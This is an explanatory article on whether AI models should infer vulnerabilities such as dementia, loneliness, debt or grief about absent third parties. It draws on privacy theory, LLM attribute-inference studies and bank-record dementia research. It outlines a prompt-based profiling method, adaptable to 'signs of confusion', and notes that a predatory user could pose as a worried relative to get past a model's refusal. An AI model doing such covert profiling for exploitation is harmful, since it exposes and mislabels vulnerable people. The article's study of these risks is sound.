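# Should AI models infer other people's vulnerabilities from their data?

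## What it means to infer a vulnerability about someone who is absent

A vulnerability is a condition or circumstance, such as cognitive decline, loneliness, debt or grief, that makes a person easier to harm or in greater need of help. Very often no document states it, and relatives, bank clerks and swindlers infer it from signs such as an unpaid bill or the same question asked twice in one week. Researchers use the term "attribute inference" for working out a fact about a person that the data does not state. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do this for anyone who pastes in some text, even if the text is about someone else.

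Suppose a daughter pastes her father's emails and bank statements into a chatbot and asks whether he shows signs of cognitive decline. A salesman asks the same about a list of customers, using messages they sent to his firm. The clues are much the same in both cases, such as repetition, muddled dates and payments that make no sense. But the daughter presumably wants to get her father to a doctor before he loses his savings, whereas the salesman may want to know which customers will forget that they have already refused. Her request would then be a safeguarding use, which aims to protect or support the person concerned, and his would be an exploitative use, which aims to gain from a person's weakness at their expense.

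"Presumably" and "may" are necessary there because the wording of a request does not establish why someone is making it. Daughters sometimes empty their fathers' accounts, and a decent firm might want to stop its staff from selling complicated contracts to people who cannot follow them.

### From stated fact to inference

Suppose the father writes in one email that his doctor has found early Alzheimer's disease. A model that repeats this stated fact has inferred nothing. Suppose instead that the model goes through four hundred emails and reports that he missed three appointments and asked for the same phone number on Monday, Tuesday and Friday. Those are extracted facts, which the daughter can check in the emails. If the model adds that he is probably in cognitive decline, it is making an inference, because that claim appears nowhere in the emails.

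*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) describes inference as two hops. The first extracts explicit facts from messages, and the second draws conclusions from those facts using general knowledge. In the paper's example, a woman asks for help with a short email requesting sick leave. A model can plausibly infer her role at work, her relationship with her manager and something about her health, though she described none of these.

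Extracting facts can be hard to separate from inferring a vulnerability in practice, because somebody has to choose which facts to extract. If a user asks for every passage in which a customer repeats himself, a model that compiles the list has supplied most of a diagnosis, even if it declines to name the condition.

### Who is involved, and how many

The daughter is the user. The developer is the company that trained the model and decided in advance, without knowing her or her father, how it should respond to such requests. Her father is the third party because the data is about him and he takes no part in the conversation. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 58 studies, uses the term "non-user" for someone in his position. Information about non-users typically reaches the model through a user's emails, messages and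 documents. They are easy to overlook partly because, as the review points out, standard chat formats put all human input into a single "user" role, so the model receives the father's words as part of his daughter's input.

Access to data does not include permission to analyse everyone in it. *ComBodied Agents* (2026), a paper on personal AI agents, gives the example that a user may share a joint calendar with an agent without authorising the agent to infer another participant's emotional state. *IDP-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models protect other people's information, treats this as a problem of interdependent privacy, where one person's privacy depends on what others decide to share.

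Researchers have given this fairly little attention. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, sorted 1,322 papers on AI and privacy and found that 5.8% dealt with inferring attributes from available data. Their table of privacy incidents labels the victim of such an inference a "bystander" and the person who obtains it a "malicious user". That row describes the salesman, but no row describes the daughter. A list of incidents naturally records harms, but a developer who used it to decide what a model should decline would have the model refuse her too.

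Leaving out a person's name protects them only if the reader of an inference cannot work out whom it describes. Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, built an app that sent contacts, calendar entries, location and ten photos from each of 465 volunteers' phones to language models, then showed each volunteer five inferences. Nearly a quarter of these concerned the user "or someone close to them", and about a tenth concerned family or a relationship. One linked the phone's owner, or someone close, to distress over memory loss. It named nobody, but the owner would probably know whose memory it was.

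Scale also changes the task. The daughter asks about one man and can check the answer against what she knows of him; perhaps he paid the plumber twice because there were two leaks. The salesman cannot do this for thousands of customers, and he hardly needs to, since a wrong guess wastes only one phone call. He may not even need to mention cognitive decline, because asking which customers would be easiest to sell to might produce much the same list. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, points out that machine learning can group people by their susceptibility to some treatment without first sorting them by any named concept.

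### Decline, loneliness, debt and grief

Cognitive decline is the most medical of the four. Diagnosing it requires a clinician and tests, and EU law protects health information more strictly, as special category data. Dementia usually gets worse, but depression, an infection or the wrong medication can cause similar signs that go away with treatment. Other people often notice the signs before the person does, which is the best argument for letting a daughter ask about her parent. The label also carries heavy stigma. If a man's family believes he has dementia, they may take away his car keys and bank card, and later make most of his decisions for him.

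Inferring debt takes little guesswork because it shows plainly in a bank statement. It often shows nowhere else, since shame leads people to hide it even from a spouse. Someone can be vulnerable because of debt without being ill, and a new job or a bankruptcy can end the debt. Not every debt makes a person vulnerable, and most people with a mortgage are fine.

Grief starts on a known date, and the family often announces the death in the newspaper. Grief carries little stigma and is not ordinarily a disorder, although the American Psychiatric Association added "prolonged grief disorder" to its diagnostic manual in 2022. For most people it eases, so an inference that someone is grieving eventually becomes outdated. This offers limited protection, because a swindler needs only the first few weeks.

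Loneliness is the hardest vulnerability to see from outside. It comes and goes, it is not a diagnosis, and it depends on how people feel about the company they have, which may be plentiful. In *Seeing Is Not Knowing*, Ding, Zelazny and colleagues (2026) had ten language models read the private Instagram messages of 80 teenagers with a history of depression or suicidal thoughts and behaviour, and predict their questionnaire answers. The models were better at predicting answers about events that happen in messages, such as insults and exclusion, than answers about feelings. In one case, a model took affectionate emojis and frequent chat as proof of belonging and gave the top score of 7 to a teenager whose own answers came to 2. A bank can confirm a debt and a clinic can investigate memory loss, but the main way to check whether someone is lonely is to ask them.

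### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity gives the most useful account of why the two requests differ. On this theory, privacy means that information flows according to the norms of the setting it came from, not that it stays secret. *Privacy*, part of the social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, gives the example of medical records. Many people would not mind if their doctor shared their records with another doctor, but would mind if the doctor sold the records to a marketing company.

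Nissenbaum describes a flow of information by five parameters: the subject, the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the "transmission principle". The transmission principle is the condition under which the information passes, such as consent, confidentiality, legal requirement or payment. Judging a flow requires knowing all five.

| Parameter | The daughter's request | The salesman's request |
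|---|---|---|
| Subject | Her father | Each customer on the list |
| Sender | Her father and his bank | The customers |
| Recipient | A relative who may have to care for him | A seller with a stake in the sale |
| Type of information | Emails and statements go in; a judgement about health comes out | Messages about orders go in; the same judgement comes out |
| Transmission principle | Family trust, perhaps with his permission, perhaps not | To get an order or a complaint dealt with |

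The model reaches the same judgement in both columns, but nearly everything else differs. A model that reacted only to the topic (health, somebody else's data) would therefore have to treat the daughter and the salesman alike. Some evidence suggests that ordinary users also care who receives an inference. Monteiro and colleagues had 18 ChatGPT users rate 215 inferences that a system had drawn from their own chat histories. On a five-point scale, average comfort was 3.75 if the AI platform used the inference, 2.58 if advertisers did, and 2.34 if outside apps used it to take actions. These users were judging inferences about themselves on a service they had chosen, whereas the father has not chosen to be involved.

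The salesman may read the messages because customers wrote them to his firm, but no customer told him about a failing memory. He inferred that himself. Nissenbaum compares such cases to a food chain, in which higher-order data is derived from lower-order data, and she denies that permission to hold the lower-order data automatically covers the higher-order data. Her best-known case is the retailer Target, which analysed purchases to identify pregnant customers. Shoppers may accept that a shop knows what they bought and still object to its knowing that they are pregnant. Nissenbaum writes that using the first to justify the second would "confuse what is possible with what is morally defensible". If anything, she suggests, the stricter norms should extend to the lower-order data, so that purchases that reveal a pregnancy get some of the protection given to the pregnancy itself.

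This argument also counts against the daughter, at least if she got the statements by logging in to her father's account without telling him. The theory favours existing norms by default, but they can be overridden. Nissenbaum would weigh the interests of everyone affected, then wider ethical and political values, then the purposes of the setting. In her medical example, patients who fear a leak lie to their doctors or stay away, which defeats the point of medicine. Similarly, a father who learns that his daughter screens his emails may write fewer of them, and then nobody will notice signs that he is vulnerable.

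The greater difficulty is that the five parameters do not include what the recipient will do with the information. If a second daughter were identical to the first except that she wanted the house, the sender, recipient, subject, type and transmission principle could all stay the same. The computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged Nissenbaum to add a "use" parameter, and she writes that she is increasingly persuaded. The addition looks hard to avoid for the present question, though a model would still have only the user's word for what the use is. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) also complain in *Position* that existing work on language models applies the theory without its fundamental tenets, and filling in a table like the one above is only the start of the analysis.

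### How a model learns to refuse

Developers first train a language model to predict text, using an enormous amount of writing. At that stage it does not consistently refuse any kind of request. They then train it on examples of good replies, including some refusals, and on pairs of replies in which people, or another model following written principles, have marked the better one. This makes the model more likely to produce replies like the preferred ones. Developers can also add separate filters that block a request or an answer, but the refusals that users see in conversation come largely from this later training.

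Training on examples gives a model a tendency rather than a set of rules. Its refusal boundary, the line between what it answers and what it declines or answers only in part, depends on which examples it happened to be trained on, and rewording a request can move it across that line. If the examples mostly showed refusals to diagnose absent people, the model will refuse the daughter. That would be over-refusal, which means declining a request that deserved an answer. If the examples mostly showed helpful replies to worried relatives, a salesman can get an answer by posing as one.

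A model can also answer in part. Ding and colleagues propose that a system separate what it observed, what it inferred and what remains unestablished. The model might then tell the daughter that her father paid one invoice twice and asked the same question in three emails. It might add that memory trouble, low mood or a new medicine could explain this, but that the emails cannot show which, so he should see a doctor. This seems a good answer, though the proposal has not been tested. The same approach does not work for the salesman, because the observations alone would give him what he wants, a list of customers who repeat themselves. A safer partial answer to him would name no one and explain how staff can recognise confusion during a call and slow the sale down.

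### Exposure and mislabelling

Inferring a vulnerability about an absent person can expose him if the inference is correct or mislabel him if it is wrong, and Ding and colleagues treat these as separate risks. The father may not have told his daughter about his memory or admitted it to himself. He has no chance to object before she reads the answer, or to correct it if it is wrong. Users in the study by Monteiro and colleagues encountered both risks. Of the 215 inferences, 15 were accurate but uncomfortable, and 22 were inaccurate and uncomfortable. Unlike the father, those users could see what the system had concluded and say it was wrong.

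Mislabelling often happens because a model attaches a true fact to the wrong person. In the teenagers' messages, one model grouped references to suicidal thoughts with replies to friends' disclosures, and predicted that a participant often talked about mental health when that participant had reported no such talk. Radway and colleagues also found inferences that were false of the phone's owner but true of someone close to them. Similarly, the father's emails about dementia clinics might be about his sister.

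Better models would ease the second worry and worsen the first. That would mostly help the daughter, who needs the right answer because a false alarm could lead to her father losing his independence. But it would be bad for the salesman's customers, because any gain in accuracy gives him a better list of people to cheat. Some people on the list will not have the condition and will get the sales calls anyway. How many depends partly on the base rate, which is the share of all his customers who have the condition.

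## Language models that profile people from their writing

How much the salesman could learn from his customers' messages depends on how well language models can infer personal facts from writing. Researchers have mostly tested this with less sensitive facts than memory loss. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), the usual starting point, tested whether models could work out from Reddit users' comments how old they were, where they lived and how much they earned. Most people on Reddit, a discussion site, write under pseudonyms.

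### How text becomes a profile

Their method takes four steps.

1. Collect the text. The researchers gathered each person's public comments, with dates, up to about four and a half pages.
2. Ask for attributes. A fixed prompt casts the model as an expert investigator, invites it to play a "guessing game" about the author, and lists what to guess. For income it offers five bands to choose from.
3. Weigh the clues. The prompt tells the model to reason step by step about both the content and the language. In the paper's example, a commuter complains about waiting at a nasty intersection for a "hook turn". GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, placed the writer in Melbourne, because drivers there are known for that manoeuvre.
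4. Return ranked guesses. For each attribute the model writes out its reasoning and then three guesses in order, in a format that a program can copy into a spreadsheet.

Older profiling software needed a separate classifier for each attribute, trained on labelled examples. With an ordinary chatbot model, a user can change the attribute by changing a few words in the prompt. They could replace "yearly income" with "signs of confusion" and run the same program, though the model might not infer confusion as accurately as income.

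### Accuracy and cost against human profilers

The test covered 520 Reddit profiles and eight attributes: age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income. Two people read every profile and recorded what they could infer. They could use a search engine and see which forum each comment came from, but the models could not. GPT-4's first guess still matched the human label 85.5% of the time, and one of its three guesses matched 95.2% of the time. It did best on sex (97.8%) and worst on income (62.5%).

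The readers took 112 hours, which at $20 an hour comes to about $2,250. GPT-4 took 27.5 minutes and cost about $20, or roughly four cents a profile. At that price the salesman could profile 10,000 customers for under $400, and prices fell soon afterwards.

The 85.5% accuracy figure measures how often GPT-4 agreed with the inferences of careful human readers, since nobody asked the Reddit users themselves. The readers recorded something for only 1,184 of the 4,160 possible combinations of person and attribute, and the test kept the 1,066 labels about which they felt at least "quite certain". The figure therefore covers only cases where the readers had found good evidence. GPT-4 also had to guess for the other three-quarters of the combinations, and the figure doesn't measure how good those guesses were.

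None of the eight attributes is a vulnerability. Income comes closest, but it doesn't show whether someone is heavily in debt.

### Depression and loneliness

*Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2026) applied much the same method to mental health. The researchers drew 240 profiles from a US government health survey, a third of them from people in serious psychological distress. One model played each person in a chat about their troubles and was told to treat personal information as private. A second model played a supportive chatbot. The researchers then gave GPT-5.4 only the transcript and asked it to infer 21 attributes, nine about health and twelve about other characteristics such as age, work and family.

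GPT-5.4 found evidence for about nine attributes per conversation. Its first guess was right 76.5% of the time, and one of its three guesses was right 94.3% of the time. Its first guess was slightly less accurate for health attributes (74.6%) than for the others (80.4%), apparently because people state their age but only hint at their mood. It correctly guessed at least one of six sensitive mental-health attributes within three guesses in 239 of the 240 conversations, and all six in 108. People in serious distress revealed no more than people in mild distress.

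These figures probably overstate what a model would infer about real people. One of the six attributes is a distress rating with only three levels, so a model allowed three guesses could name them all. The simulated people were also much too forthcoming: how depressed they felt came up in 86% of their chats, compared with 27% of the real counselling transcripts that Wang and colleagues used for comparison. And everyone in the experiment had come to talk about their troubles, while the father's emails to his plumber would give a model far less evidence.

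Loneliness is harder to check, as Ding and colleagues found when models misread teenagers' affectionate messages. In *Why Are We Lonely?* (2026), Kim, Paek and colleagues tried to measure it in Reddit posts by people who care for a sick or ageing relative. Nursing researchers rewrote a standard questionnaire, the UCLA Loneliness Scale, so that one person could fill it in about another. The reader marks each of 15 statements, such as that the author is unhappy doing so many things alone, as "yes", "no" or "not judgeable". GPT-5's marks matched a human annotator's on 76% of items for caregivers and 80% for other people.

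That is decent agreement, but it rests on two sets of 29 and 31 posts, which the researchers picked because they had already scored high for loneliness. So the test can't show how often GPT-5 would call people lonely when they aren't. There is some reason to worry about such errors, because the model did worst on "no", the mark for evidence against loneliness, matching the annotator on only 63% of those items for caregivers and 47% for the others. The annotator was a student reading the same posts, so the test doesn't check the model's answers against how the writers felt.

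The caregivers' posts also describe people who didn't write them. Kim and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o, pull nine details from each post, including the patient's age, sex and diagnosis, and it was right 88% of the time. Most of this is extracting stated facts, which is easier than inferring unstated ones. Still, a man with dementia can end up in a dataset because his daughter asked strangers for advice. The researchers wanted to understand why caregivers are lonely. Their pipeline narrowed 28,351 posts to 387 by caregivers who seemed very lonely, and that shortlist would also be useful to a swindler.

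### Clues that an assistant adds

People increasingly let an AI assistant write their messages, and the assistant may know things about them that the recipient does not. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested whether sensitive facts about the sender could be inferred from such messages. They gave an assistant a fictional user's stored memories, including a few records that pointed to one sensitive attribute, and asked it to answer a routine request about a hotel, a flight or a dinner. A second model saw only the reply and gave up to three guesses about the sender. The ten sensitive attributes were six health conditions, two religions, low income and financial distress.

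The researchers told the assistants not to overshare, and three of the five models almost never named the attribute. The second model still guessed it correctly in 25.2% of cases for GPT-6.1 Sol, 16.3% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 16.2% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The clues were mostly small accommodations nobody had asked for. For example, an assistant writing for a user in financial distress asked whether the company would cover the lodging, and one writing for a user on a low income accepted a longer ride to save money.

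Solvent people also do both of these things. Huang and colleagues allowed for lucky guesses by subtracting the rate at which the second model named the attribute when the memories contained no trace of it. But they counted a case as a leak if any of five replies revealed the attribute, so a single reply would leak less often than these figures suggest. Removing the attribute's name from the stored records barely helped. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the rate of correct first guesses fell from 21.0% to 20.6%.

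This changes the salesman's position a little, because the message he receives may contain evidence of money trouble that the customer did not write and perhaps did not read closely before it went out.

### Starting from a username or a name

Some models can also collect the data themselves. In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025) gave models with web access only usernames from X, formerly Twitter. The models looked up the accounts and guessed each owner's age, gender, social class and politics. For 1,384 people who had given their real details in an earlier survey, two OpenAI models scored above 50% on age, gender and social class, and one of them also did so on politics.

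This result is less impressive than it sounds. One age band covered everyone from 25 to 64, and the median age in the survey was 33, so a model could have passed 50% on age by always answering "adult". The models also guessed these attributes for accounts that X had suspended, where they could see only a name and a picture. None of the four attributes is a vulnerability. The experiment does establish that a user no longer needs to have someone's writing to get a model to profile them.

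A model can infer much less from a name alone. *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026) presents a tool that tests which facts a model connects with a person's name, without any posts or web search. 303 EU residents entered their own names, chose which facts to test, and marked GPT-4o's answers. Its top guesses were right 45% of the time overall, 94% for sex, and 84% for sexual orientation. Sexual orientation is not in itself a vulnerability, but the result is sensitive because EU law treats orientation as special category data.

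Some of that success came from questions that were easy to guess. GPT-4o was right for seven of the eight participants who asked how many people they had killed, presumably because the answer is almost always zero. The tool also gave the model the first two characters of the true answer, mixed in with random pairs of letters. Staufer and Morehouse corrected for what the model would answer about an unnamed person, but the hint may still have helped. The models' confidence was also a poor guide to their accuracy. They tended to answer with high confidence that people were ambidextrous, and GPT-4o got handedness right for one participant in 17.

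The results that come nearest to a vulnerability are scattered across these studies:

| What the model had to infer | What it had to go on | First guess correct | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past or present mental-health condition | Simulated support chat | 94.9% of 234 | Wang and colleagues |
| How often the person gets emotional support | Simulated support chat | 39.6% of 164 | Wang and colleagues |
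| Family income relative to the poverty line | Simulated support chat | 3 of 8 | Wang and colleagues |
| Income band | Reddit comments | 62.5% of 40 | Staab and colleagues |
| Medical condition | A name | 0 of 9 | Staufer and Morehouse |
| Net worth | A name | 0 of 3 | Staufer and Morehouse |

Several of these samples are tiny, but the models seem to do well at inferring conditions that people talk about, and much worse at inferring how supported people feel or how much money they have. None of the experiments tested for grief or cognitive decline, so we can't answer the daughter's question about her father from them.

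### Claims that the evidence does not support

An accuracy score covers only the questions a researcher chose to ask, so it is a poor measure of what a model adds when it writes freely about someone. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) measured these additions with a test called MirageBench. They gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 fictional people and set six tasks, such as choosing a birthday present, describing the person's home or identifying what stresses the person most. A separate model then sorted all 143,616 resulting claims into four classes.

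Suppose the three facts about a woman are that she is a software engineer, went rock climbing at the weekend and has a cat. A "grounded" claim restates a fact, such as that she climbs. A "reasonable" claim goes one common-sense step further, such as that she would use climbing chalk. A "stereotype" relies on a generalisation about her group instead of evidence about her, such as that a software engineer must have a sleek modern flat. A "fabricated" claim has no basis in the facts, such as that the flat has warm lighting and a few plants. Sun and colleagues count stereotypes and fabrications as over-inference.

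Every model over-inferred in 35% to 49% of its claims. Outright invention was about three times as common as stereotyping. The over-inference rate varied by task, from 27% for the birthday present to 58% for the home. It was about 40% for the question about stress, which is the closest to a vulnerability. If the salesman asked a model what was troubling each of his customers, on similarly thin evidence, he might get a fluent answer for every one of them and have no idea which answers had any basis.

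Over-inference is different from inaccuracy. The judging model checked only whether the three facts supported a claim, so an unsupported guess counted as a fault even if it was correct. The test was also harsh, because nobody can describe a stranger's flat from only three facts without making things up. The daughter has four hundred emails, which can answer at least part of her question.

The form of the request made a large difference. When the researchers asked the same models to list what they could infer and link each item to its evidence, the judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of the items incorrect. So the daughter would probably do better to ask for a list of possible signs, with the email behind each, than for a description of her father's state of mind. She should not rely on the model to grade itself. The models that reported the least over-inference in their own answers tended to over-infer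 the most, although a correlation across only 12 models is imprecise. The small model Qwen3-8B flagged 13% of its own claims, while the judge flagged 49% of them.

A bad inference can also persist. In a small pilot with two fictional people, the researchers had models keep notes over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5 noted early on that one of the people had an "urban professional lifestyle", and kept the note after that person described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. The instructions favoured keeping old notes, so this shows only that the problem can occur. An assistant that once noted "possibly confused" about a user's father, for example, might keep treating him as confused long after a change of medicine had ended his confusion.

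### Whether people can see it coming

People may struggle to protect themselves by watching what they write, because they are only slightly better than chance at recognizing what a model could infer from a text. *Beyond PII* (Wang, Taft and colleagues, 2025) asked 240 US adults to read short synthetic comments and judge which of eight attributes a model could infer from each. The attributes, which included job and home town, were the same eight that Staab and colleagues had used, so the survey did not directly test vulnerabilities. Each participant saw four comments. On average, they spotted the exposed attribute 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random answers. 8% of participants caught all four, and 14% caught none. People who used chatbots every day did no better than people who rarely used them. All participants knew that the survey was about privacy, which should have made them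 more alert than usual.

Even when the researchers told participants what attribute a comment exposed and asked them to rewrite the comment to hide it, only 28% of the rewrites worked. With the same instructions, 50% of ChatGPT's rewrites worked. Most participants paraphrased the comment but left the clue in place. One comment mentioned that people respected the writer more for "driving them around", and a model inferred that the writer was a taxi driver. A participant changed the phrase to giving people rides, but the model made the same inference. Making the text vaguer worked more often than rewording it.

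Software that removes personal details has a similar weakness. Staab and colleagues ran the Reddit comments in their study through a commercial tool that blanks out names, places, dates and numbers. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from 86% to 55%, which is still high for text with the place names removed. Across the attributes they tested, the tool helped much more when a comment stated the fact outright than when the clue was subtle.

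A taxi driver who learns all this can at least stop mentioning his passengers, but the father cannot edit out his repetition because he does not remember his earlier emails. Those emails are also already in his daughter's inbox and the salesman's files.

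## Bank records that show cognitive decline before a diagnosis

The daughter also has her father's bank statements, and researchers have looked for cognitive decline much more directly in financial records than in messages. Doctors have for years told families to "look for dementia in the checkbook", according to *Could your bank account reveal dementia before diagnosis*, an article from the University of Colorado's Anschutz medical campus. Managing money takes memory, attention, arithmetic and a sense of risk, so a person can start to have trouble with it before becoming obviously forgetful. In three large studies, researchers found that these problems do appear early on average, but the differences are mostly far too small to show whether a particular person is declining.

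### Ten years of records at a British bank

*Early Behavioral Markers of Loss of Financial Capacity* (Trendl, Anwyl-Irvine and colleagues, 2025) used the records of Lloyds Banking Group, where some of the researchers work. A bank doesn't hold its customers' diagnoses, so the researchers relied on powers of attorney, which in the UK let people choose someone they trust (an attorney) to manage their money if they become unable to. When an attorney registers the document with the bank, the bank asks whether the customer has lost financial capacity. The researchers studied the records of 16,742 customers whose attorneys had said yes, covering the ten years before each registration.

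They matched each of these customers with three others who had no known loss of capacity, giving 50,226 controls. At the start of the ten years, the two groups were similar in age, sex, money coming in, number of transactions and neighbourhood poverty. Each control also got a randomly chosen "registration date", so that both groups' records covered the same calendar years. Otherwise, a general change such as the drop in hotel stays during the pandemic could have looked like a symptom.

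The researchers then compared the groups on 344 indicators. Of these, 303 were categories of transaction, such as clothing or gas bills, and 41 were other records, such as logins and lost cards. These are some of the differences in the last five years before registration:

| Indicator | Customers who lost capacity, compared with controls |
|---|---|
| Paid for a hotel at least once | 9.6 percentage points fewer |
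| Bought clothing | 9.1 points fewer |
| Spent money on gardening | 7.9 points fewer |
| Paid for gas or electricity | 5.1 points more |
| Received attendance allowance, a benefit for people who need help with personal care | 29.8 points more |
| Internet banking logins | 1.0 fewer per month |
| Lost or stolen cards | 0.005 more per month |
| PIN resets | 0.002 more per month |
| Fraud reports | 0.0003 more per month |

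Over five years at the rates in the last three rows, 100 people who were losing capacity would report about 30 more lost or stolen cards than 100 controls, ask for about 12 more PIN resets and report about two more frauds. The study could detect such small differences because it was so large.

Fraud is probably more common than the reported figure, since people don't report fraud they haven't noticed. Reports jumped in the month of registration. Either the fraud had prompted the family to act, or the attorney found it after getting access to the account. The average loss was £505, but losses varied so widely that some customers must have lost many thousands.

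Financial errors became more common only about two years before registration, but spending on charity, insurance and household bills was already higher ten years before. Trendl and colleagues suggest that some customers forgot an existing direct debit and set up another, or left appliances running. That may be right, but the records go back only ten years before registration, so the groups may have always differed for some reason that the matching missed.

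Many of the signs also fit physical frailty. Someone with bad hips may stop staying in hotels and start receiving attendance allowance but still be able to manage money. The study didn't compare its customers with people who had other illnesses, so it can't separate cognitive decline from frailty.

### Missed payments in American credit files

Two American studies did make that comparison, using diagnoses. *Financial Presentation of Alzheimer Disease and Related Dementias* (Nicholas, Langa and colleagues, 2021) linked credit reports to claims from Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. The study followed 81,364 people who lived alone, so no spouse could take over their bills. Of these, 27,302 were diagnosed with Alzheimer's disease or a related dementia.

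Six years before diagnosis, 7.7% of people later diagnosed with dementia had a payment at least 30 days overdue, compared with 7.3% of similar people who were never diagnosed. Just after diagnosis, the figures were 7.9% and 6.9%. People who later developed arthritis or glaucoma or broke a hip showed no such rise beforehand, which is decent evidence that the late payments came from failing cognition rather than poor health in general.

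The gap appears only after a statistical adjustment for age, other illnesses, earlier credit scores and other factors. The adjustment is sensible because the people with dementia were nearly five years older on average. Without it, both groups missed payments equally often over the whole period, at an average rate of 7.8%, so a bank that looked only for late payers would have found no more dementia among them than among everyone else.

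Gresenz, Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *The financial consequences of undiagnosed memory disorders*, repeated the analysis on about 2.4 million people, using credit data from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. They measured how each person's record changed over time. The effect was tiny six to seven years before diagnosis but grew steadily. A year before diagnosis, the chance of an overdue payment had risen by 1.5 percentage points from a baseline of 7.6%. People began having trouble with credit cards about six years before diagnosis and with mortgages about three years before, perhaps because more people pay their mortgage automatically.

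For people living alone, this effect a year before diagnosis was 2.8 times as large as Nicholas and colleagues had found. The newer estimate is probably more accurate because the study matched the two sets of records by Social Security number. The earlier study used details such as date of birth and neighbourhood, which will sometimes match one person's illness to another person's debts.

Even so, the change is hard to see in any individual. Credit scores fell by an average of 5 to 7 points in the year before diagnosis, on a scale from 280 to 850. A typical person's score differs from the average by far more than that for reasons unrelated to memory.

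### Why a group difference is not a test

A sign's likelihood ratio measures how strongly it indicates that a particular customer has a condition. The ratio is the share of people with the condition who show the sign, divided by the share of people without it who do. For a missed payment six years before diagnosis, it is 7.7 ÷ 7.3, or about 1.05.

Suppose that 5% of a bank's older customers are in the early stages of dementia, which is odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying the odds by the likelihood ratio gives 1.05 to 19, so a customer who misses a payment has about a 5.3% chance of being in the early stages. With the larger effect that Gresenz and colleagues found one year before diagnosis, the ratio is about 1.2 and the chance is 5.9%.

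The big gap for attendance allowance looks more promising, but a gap alone does not determine the ratio. For example, a 30-point gap gives a ratio of 4 if 40% of one group and 10% of the other received the allowance, but only 1.5 if the shares were 90% and 60%. People also have to apply for this benefit, so somebody has usually noticed that they need help before the payments appear in the account.

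In practice, a bank would combine many signs. For example, a screen might have a sensitivity of 70%, meaning it flags 70% of people who have the condition, and a specificity of 90%, meaning it leaves 90% of people without the condition unflagged. If 500 of 10,000 customers have the condition, the screen flags 350 of them and misses 150 who needed help. It also flags 10% of the other 9,500 customers, or 950 people. Only 350 of the 1,300 flags, or 27%, are correct.

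The table compares this imaginary screen with three real results, all applied to the same 10,000 customers. The last row uses a model from *Predicting the onset of Alzheimer's disease and related dementia* (2024) that predicts dementia from health records. It had a sensitivity of 47.5% and a specificity of 82.9% in testing.

| What triggers the flag | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share correct |
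|---|---|---|---|
| A missed payment, at the rates six years before diagnosis | 39 | 694 | 5.3% |
| A missed payment, at the rates one year before diagnosis | 46 | 722 | 5.9% |
| The imaginary screen | 350 | 950 | 27% |
| The health-record model | 238 | 1,625 | 13% |

So the imaginary screen is probably more accurate than a bank's real one would be. Its specificity is even slightly higher than that of Medicare claims, which record doctors' diagnoses. Gresenz and colleagues cite specificity estimates of 88% and 89% for the claims.

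In principle, 344 weak signs could add up to a screen this good, since about 40 would be enough if they were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of 1.05. But the signs in bank records are not independent, since a customer who stops travelling also has less reason to buy clothes. Trendl and colleagues described differences between groups and did not build a screen, so their study gives no sensitivity or specificity to put in the table.

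Anyone who builds a screen from such data should be careful when reporting its accuracy. A quarter of the people in the Lloyds study had lost capacity, because the researchers chose three controls for each case. The imaginary screen's flags would be right 70% of the time in that sample, compared with 27% among the bank's customers. *Development of machine learning models for prediction of current and future dementia* (2025) gives a real example. On test data adjusted to contain more dementia cases, up to 85% of one model's positive predictions were correct. On the original data, where few people had dementia, the share was low for all the models. The paper treats the scarcity of cases as a reason to distrust the low figures, but they are the relevant ones for a bank, because few of its customers have dementia either.

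The base rate of dementia depends on whom the bank screens. Over 11% of Americans aged 65 or older have dementia, and at a base rate of 11%, nearly half of the hypothetical screen's flags would be correct. But that figure includes people who already have a diagnosis, so the base rate would be lower for a bank looking only for undiagnosed cases. If the bank screened adults of all ages and 1% had dementia, 7% of the flags would be correct.

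The daughter is in a better position than the bank because she is asking about one man who already worries her. If men like him have a 30% chance of being in decline, a flag from the imaginary screen would raise it to 75%, provided the flag is based on something other than what first worried her. A single missed payment would raise it only to about 31%. A language model that told her a late gas bill was a warning sign of dementia would mislead her about her father, even though the finding is true of groups.

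### What a bank can do with a flag

When nearly three in four flags are wrong, a bank should choose its response mostly by how it would affect customers who are well. Freezing the accounts of 950 such customers would be a scandal, while phoning them unnecessarily would be a nuisance.

The mildest step is to phone the customer and ask whether they meant to pay the roofer twice, without mentioning memory. A customer who did mean to can clear it up in a minute, though some will find the call patronising and others will suspect fraud, since scammers also phone people pretending to be their bank. The bank can reduce that suspicion by asking customers to ring back on the number printed on their card.

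The bank can also alert a trusted contact whom the customer has named in advance, but what it tells the contact matters. Joanne Hsu, who worked on the 2021 credit study with Nicholas, proposes alerting customers and their contacts to changes in the customer's financial patterns, according to CUNA Strategic Services' *Researcher Says Financial Institutions Can Protect Account Holders With Dementia*. An article from University College Dublin (UCD) goes further, suggesting that banks could tell a nominee about suspected early signs of dementia.

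Hsu's version seems clearly better because a changed pattern is a fact that the family can check against the statements. Suspected dementia is an inference, and a bank using the imaginary screen would pass on a false one to up to 950 families. Some of the customers wrongly suspected might then lose control of their money. Even a correct alert can do harm if the trusted contact is the one taking the money.

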